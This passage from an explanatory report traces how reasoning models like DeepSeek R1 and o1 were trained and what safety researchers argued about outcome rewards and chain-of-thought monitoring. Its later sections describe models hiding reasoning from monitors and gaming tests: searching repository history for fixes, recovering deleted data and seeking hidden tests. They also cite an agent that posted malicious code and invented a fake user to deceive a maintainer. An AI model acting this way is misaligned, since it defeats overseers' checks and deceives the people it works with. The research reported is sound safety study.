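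R1-Zero also began to check its work more often. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's answers and found they became five to seven times as common during training. The answers also got much longer, which may explain part of the increase. The word "wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, so the higher limit may have contributed.

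Another possible explanation is that the base model had already seen text like o1's. DeepSeek said its web data included many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it had not added them deliberately. To check this explanation, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. A model can therefore improve substantially through this training without having learned from o1, though this one remained far below R1-Zero.

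DeepSeek had tried process rewards early in the project and given them up. It had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning, and more trouble telling whether a step was right. Labels from models were unreliable, labels from people would not scale, and process rewards also risked reward hacking. DeepSeek still thought process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

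DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags, a value network guided the search over these steps, and DeepSeek trained both the model and the value network on the results. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. When DeepSeek capped the number of branches, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value network good enough to guide the search. It added that these failures did not mean the methods could never work.

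The finished R1 went through more stages of training than R1-Zero. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples, favoring reasoning that included reflection and verification. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains in a more conversational style, and a language model imitated their rewrites to produce more. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used guess and check on a large scale, sampling several answers to each of a large set of problems, keeping the correct ones, and using about 600,000 of them for further fine-tuning. For some of these problems, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, judged whether the answer agreed with a reference. Lambert had been right that outcome rewards were important and that language models would do some of the judging, but he had expected them to judge steps, and in R1 they judged final answers.

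Qwen gave a similar account in March 2025, when it released the finished QwQ-32B. It said it had first used outcome-based rewards for mathematics and programming, using a program to check final answers and a server to run code against tests. A shorter second stage added a general reward model and some rule-based checks to improve other abilities.

That account does not cover QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November, but one of DeepSeek's experiments is relevant. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The trained model scored 47.0% on AIME and 91.6% on MATH, close to QwQ-32B-Preview on both. So Qwen could have reached the preview's level without process rewards, though it may have used them.

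R1 shows that a developer can get o1-like results on mathematics without process rewards or tree search. This makes Lambert's second account of o1 more plausible than his first, but it doesn't show what OpenAI did. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote on X in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, without saying which. In a video that Rush and Ritter quoted, an OpenAI researcher had said that reinforcement learning on a model's own chains of thought worked better than training on chains written by people, which is compatible with all four hypotheses.

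### How far attention moved from human preferences

DeepSeek still used preference-based rewards in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, and its results suggest why:

| | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

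AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model to compare answers to open-ended prompts. R1-Zero did badly on both, whereas DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, scored 70.0% on AlpacaEval and 85.5% on ArenaHard. The last stage of R1's training improved its scores on these tests a great deal and its AIME score very little. One can't attribute the whole improvement to preference rewards, because DeepSeek changed the mix of prompts at the same time.

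These preferences also came from a model, not directly from people. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The instructions for these comparisons came from ArenaHard, so R1 may have done well on that benchmark partly because it had trained towards the same style of judging. But R1 also did well with human voters on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place with o1 in the ranking that corrects for style.

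Because of reward hacking, DeepSeek kept the preference training short and said that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing was an open problem. Some checkable tasks, such as work on real software projects, were also difficult because their tests take a long time to run. DeepSeek therefore did little reinforcement learning on software tasks, and R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

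Researchers' move towards checkable tasks drew criticism. Ross Taylor said in an interview with Interconnects that reasoning research after R1 had focused far too much on mathematics and code, and that AIME has so few problems that its scores are very noisy. By then, Lambert was hearing most about rubrics, in which a language model grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt. Like the model graders in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond verifiable rewards. These are two researchers' impressions, and they are better evidence of the direction of interest than of its size.

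Researchers also disagree about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in April 2025 that base models, given enough attempts, solved more problems than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. A month later, an NVIDIA team reported that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it had.

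## What safety researchers said about training on outcomes

Two years before o1, some safety researchers argued that developers should reward a model's reasoning as well as its results. They feared that a model trained on results alone would learn to reason in ways people could not follow. DeepSeek later trained R1 mostly by rewarding results, and OpenAI probably trained o1 the same way, so later measurements of such models can test that fear.

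### The case for rewarding steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind gave a simple version of the argument in 2022. Training selects for steps that people understand if people score each step, but if only the final answer counts, it may find strategies that are hard to understand whenever those are the easiest way to a high score. Their experiments gave this only weak support. After they added reinforcement learning on final answers, a fine-tuned model gave fewer wrong answers and made more reasoning mistakes, but the increase in mistakes was not statistically significant.

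Safety researchers also worried about manipulation. A model rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could gain by changing what users want. If people instead evaluate each action separately, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for that action, so training does not encourage the model to change those preferences.

OpenAI made a similar case in 2023, in its post on process supervision and the accompanying paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It argued that process supervision trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision "may reward an unaligned process". Safer methods often make a model less capable, which researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI reported a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, based on its comparison of the two reward models. But it used those reward models only to choose among finished solutions,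 so the result doesn't show that a language model trained on process rewards would keep its reasoning understandable, or that such training would be competitive. DeepSeek later decided that training on process rewards wasn't worth the computation.

Anthropic went further in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), writing that limiting training to process-oriented learning "might be the simplest way to ameliorate a host ..." with advanced AI. It expected experts to keep understanding a model trained this way, since the model would have to justify its steps to them. It also expected people to give negative feedback to steps such as acquiring resources or deceiving someone, even when those steps led to success.

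### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

When OpenAI launched o1, it ruled out training policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought. It argued that a developer could check the chain of thought for signs that the model is manipulating the user, provided the text is legible (people can follow it) and faithful (it reflects how the model reached its answer). OpenAI ruled out the training because this monitoring also requires the model to be free to write down whatever it is thinking.

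This only partly conflicts with the earlier case for process supervision. A developer could reward correct algebra steps and still follow OpenAI's rule, because that reward doesn't teach a model which thoughts are acceptable. Rewarding steps that people approve of more generally would break the rule.

OpenAI named three factors in its decision to hide the raw chain of thought from users: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. It also did not want to show users an unaligned chain of thought directly. It did not say how much each reason counted. A company can monitor text that its users also see, but showing it to them gives the company a reason to train it to be presentable, which would spoil it for monitoring. The competitive reason is more direct, since rivals can't train their own models on reasoning they can't see. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the text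 had disadvantages, and offered users a model-written summary.

### Deliberative alignment

Three months later, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described how the company had taught its o-series models to follow its safety policies. The method combines process and outcome supervision.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It inserts the relevant safety policy into the model's instructions, gives the model a prompt, and collects the chain of thought and the answer. A separate judge model with access to the policy filters these examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it. This step trains the model on process, because it learns from the chain of thought as well as the answer. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning,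 using a reward from the judge.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks o1, in a simple letter-substitution code, for a way to take payments that the police cannot trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, works through the policy and decides to refuse.

Nobody labels the answers by hand. Like a model grader in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, the judge can make mistakes that the model learns to exploit. But the standard is a text that people can read and amend, unlike a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons. In OpenAI's September tests, o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of a set of jailbreaks and other difficult prompts, against 71.4% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in too many ways to credit the whole gain to this method.

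The fine-tuning stage is in tension with what OpenAI had said in September, because it trains the model on chains of thought that discuss the policy, which comes close to training policy compliance onto them. When o1 writes that a request breaks the rules, it is partly reproducing the kind of text OpenAI trained it to write. OpenAI was stricter about reinforcement learning, where it later said its policy was not to grade the chain of thought directly.

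### Demski's objection and the replies

Abram Demski, a researcher with ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *o1 is a bad idea* in November 2024. Demski started from the view that GPT-4 was better behaved than early AI safety discussions had suggested. If someone asks it for a plan to make paperclips, the plan does not involve turning the solar system into paperclips, because GPT-4 has learned ordinary human concepts from human text. But its versions of those concepts are rough, and they fail under heavy optimisation. Training on outcomes is heavy optimisation, so it makes a slightly wrong goal more harmful.

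Demski was also worried about the chain of thought. When GPT-4 reasons step by step, the text seems to help because of what the words mean. o1's training rewards any text that leads to better answers. That text might be sounder reasoning, or it might be phrasing that steers the model towards the right answer in ways no reader would notice, and in principle o1 could develop a private language.

Some of the replies accepted the danger and still thought that models like o1 might be safer than the alternatives. One commenter made this conditional on the reasoning staying faithful under reinforcement learning, which the commenter considered possible but not automatic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, answered that it depended on the alternative. He ranked four designs from safest to least safe:

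1. A pretrained model with a little RLHF, inside software that calls it many times.
2. A model trained to write long chains of thought, with techniques that try to keep them faithful.
3. The same without those techniques, so that the chain of thought drifts into an optimised jargon.
4. A model that reasons in internal numerical states ("neuralese") instead of text.

Kokotajlo predicted that capability would increase down the list, and that companies would move down it while explaining why each move was fine. He thought faithful reasoning would let developers notice when training had failed to give a model good goals, and try something else, but he did not think it would itself give a model good goals.

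One technique for keeping reasoning faithful uses a paraphraser to reword the chain of thought so that any code hidden in the exact wording is lost. Another, which Kokotajlo called "shoggoth/face", uses one model to reason and another to write the presentable reply, so that the developer has less reason to polish the reasoning. Simply rewarding a chain of thought for being understandable would not meet Demski's objection because, as someone pointed out in a reply, the scorer could miss the same hidden patterns that a human reader misses.

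The longest exchange was about how often a model gets feedback. Demski contrasted RLHF, where feedback is dense and there is little incentive to seek power or resources as a means to an end, with chess, where feedback is sparse and that incentive is strong. Demski thought o1 was a move towards chess. But an RLHF reward model also gives one score to a whole answer, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. o1 changed how much text the model could write before it was scored. Demski's main opponent replied that training on sparse feedback would be too inefficient to compete, but was referring to goals that take a year or more, with no reward along the way. R1-Zero's success with one score per answer therefore doesn't test that claim.

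*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, from December 2024, extended the argument to planning. It argued that training a model to solve hard problems pushes it to plan ahead and exceed human abilities, while training it to imitate human text creates little such pressure. The author objected to reinforcement learning meant to add new abilities, but not to RLHF, which mostly directs abilities a model already has. The author also argued that requiring the reasoning to look logical would not be enough, because logical-looking text can carry extra information that only the model understands.

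One commenter thought the fair comparison was between models of equal ability, since a weak text generator that reasons at length in words does more of its work in the open than a strong one that reasons internally. The author answered that this skips the most important question, whether to build models of that ability at all. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether developers could be persuaded to stop, and another commenter put the chance of that at approximately zero. That commenter was somewhat reassured that OpenAI was rewarding correct answers to questions, not success in the outside world. The author agreed that rewarding success in the outside world would be far more dangerous, and expected it to become common soon.

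Some people were also unsure what kind of reward o1 had received. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, written after OpenAI announced o1's successor o3, at first treated reinforcement learning on the chain of thought as process supervision, and therefore as weakly good news. Its author later withdrew that view, citing a comment by Kokotajlo, and concluded that more such training would be bad for safety.

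### Had safety researchers agreed to avoid outcome rewards?

In July 2025, researchers from several organisations published a position paper urging developers to keep chains of thought readable enough to monitor. One of its lead authors presented it in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, and said the field was lucky to have models that reason in natural language.

In a dispute about history that followed the paper, one commenter argued that safety researchers' consensus a couple of years earlier had favoured process rewards over outcome rewards, and quoted texts from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in support. The commenter said this preference had faded mainly because outcome rewards worked better, and expected developers to abandon a rule against optimising the chain of thought about as quickly if breaking it became useful enough.

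Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, an adviser on the paper, remembered things differently. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had wanted outcome rewards for safety reasons, because these kept training pressure off the chain of thought. Perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind had favoured process rewards for safety reasons. He thought that Anthropic, at most, had taken a stand against outcome rewards. Shah still favoured process rewards, but mainly for long tasks with vague goals, and said he would never have opposed outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers. Another participant also remembered that some safety researchers had tried to oppose outcome rewards but most had not.

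The documents fit Shah's account better. They recommend process supervision, Anthropic's most strongly, but the quoted passages contain no promise to avoid outcome rewards. OpenAI's launch post for o1 also gives the safety argument that Shah remembered hearing there.

### Whether the reasoning stayed readable

By July 2025, models had not developed the private language that Demski feared, though QwQ's switches between languages in November 2024 had looked like an early sign of it. Researchers said in the position paper that they could follow the reasoning of current models most of the time. The commenter who had opened the historical dispute agreed that outcome rewards were not yet producing opaque reasoning.

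Researchers have no standard way to measure how legible a model's reasoning is. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some earlier studies asked people whether they could interpret the text, some asked an AI judge, and one tested whether weaker models could use it to catch bad answers. Text can read smoothly but skip a critical step that only a stronger model could fill in.

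OpenAI measures how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor reads. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had not materially reduced monitorability. This is the most direct evidence against the prediction that outcome training would soon make reasoning useless to a monitor, although it comes from a developer whose own models were among those tested. The researchers warned that monitorability might not survive different training procedures or further scaling.

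It is harder to establish whether models use the reasoning they write, and two papers from 2026 suggest different answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether 16 models' answers depended on individual steps. On grade-school mathematics, R1's steps were necessary 91–93% of the time. For Claude Opus the figure was 15% or less on all six tasks tested, even though its answers were 86–96% accurate. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, since o4-mini also relied on its steps. But few models support this explanation, and R1's figure fell to 40% when it judged the sentiment of short texts. The test also can't rule out Demski's scenario, because a model that steered itself with hidden cues would depend on its written steps too.

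*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that outcome rewards alone did not guarantee that a model's reasoning affected its answer, or that an outside checker could reach the same answer from that reasoning. Adding a reward for these two properties improved both without reducing accuracy. So outcome training can make a model's answer depend on its reasoning, as seen in R1, but does not ensure this.

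Small changes to training may matter a good deal. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway. The model's reasoning did not match its actions in a run with a KL penalty, which holds a model close to its starting point, but did match them in a run without the penalty. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning looking normal while the reward changed the behaviour, but two runs are too few to establish that.

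Penalising a model for unwanted thoughts can teach it to hide them. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* focused on those effects, warning that developers might have missed evidence of misaligned goals and that misalignment might spread to later models trained partly on the affected model's outputs.

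Anthropic had made the same mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood said that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring chains of thought, so preventing this had not been a top priority. Two leading developers had thus trained against the chain of thought, as the commenter of July 2025 expected, but they did it by accident rather than to gain an advantage.

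### How often models game checkable rewards

In March 2025, OpenAI described a reasoning model that it was training to make partly written software pass its tests. During training, the model found two ways of cheating that affected nearly all the training environments. A monitor that could read the model's chain of thought was very successful at catching attempts to subvert the tests. The episode supports both Demski's warning about misspecified goals and the reply that readable reasoning lets developers see when something has gone wrong.

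How often finished models cheat depends heavily on the model and the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9%. R1-Zero is the purest case of training on checked outcomes, so its having the highest rate fits Demski's argument. But it also lacked the later training that developers give public models, which could explain some of the gap. Both o1 and R1-Zero tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on the harder versions.

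A model that scores low on one such test may still cheat elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of exploitable flaw in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict what it would do in another.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measured the rate of confirmed cheating on five sets of tasks for AI agents. The rate generally rose from one model release to the next, up to the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The paper describes this trend but does not treat it as a measure of the models' character, because the rate also depends on how many ways to cheat each task leaves open, and a more capable model may find more of them.

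*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) reports the most recent results. It tested models on hard programming problems they had not seen before, in an environment built to resist cheating. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, most often on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the published fix, some recovered deleted data from the version-control system, and some searched the file system for hidden tests. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models. Its explanation is that models learn the habit in training environments that leak answers and keep it when the leaks are gone. This is plausible, but the experiments observed finished models, so they don't show where the habit came from.

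Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a much broader warning in Toronto that month. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported the argument that training gives models an incentive to score highly rather than help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The grading in question was RLHF, so the warning covers learned rewards as well as checked ones. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the AI Security Institute was evaluating. It posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable.

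*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That is a personal forecast, and cheating on programming tests is much less serious than a takeover. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, though he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
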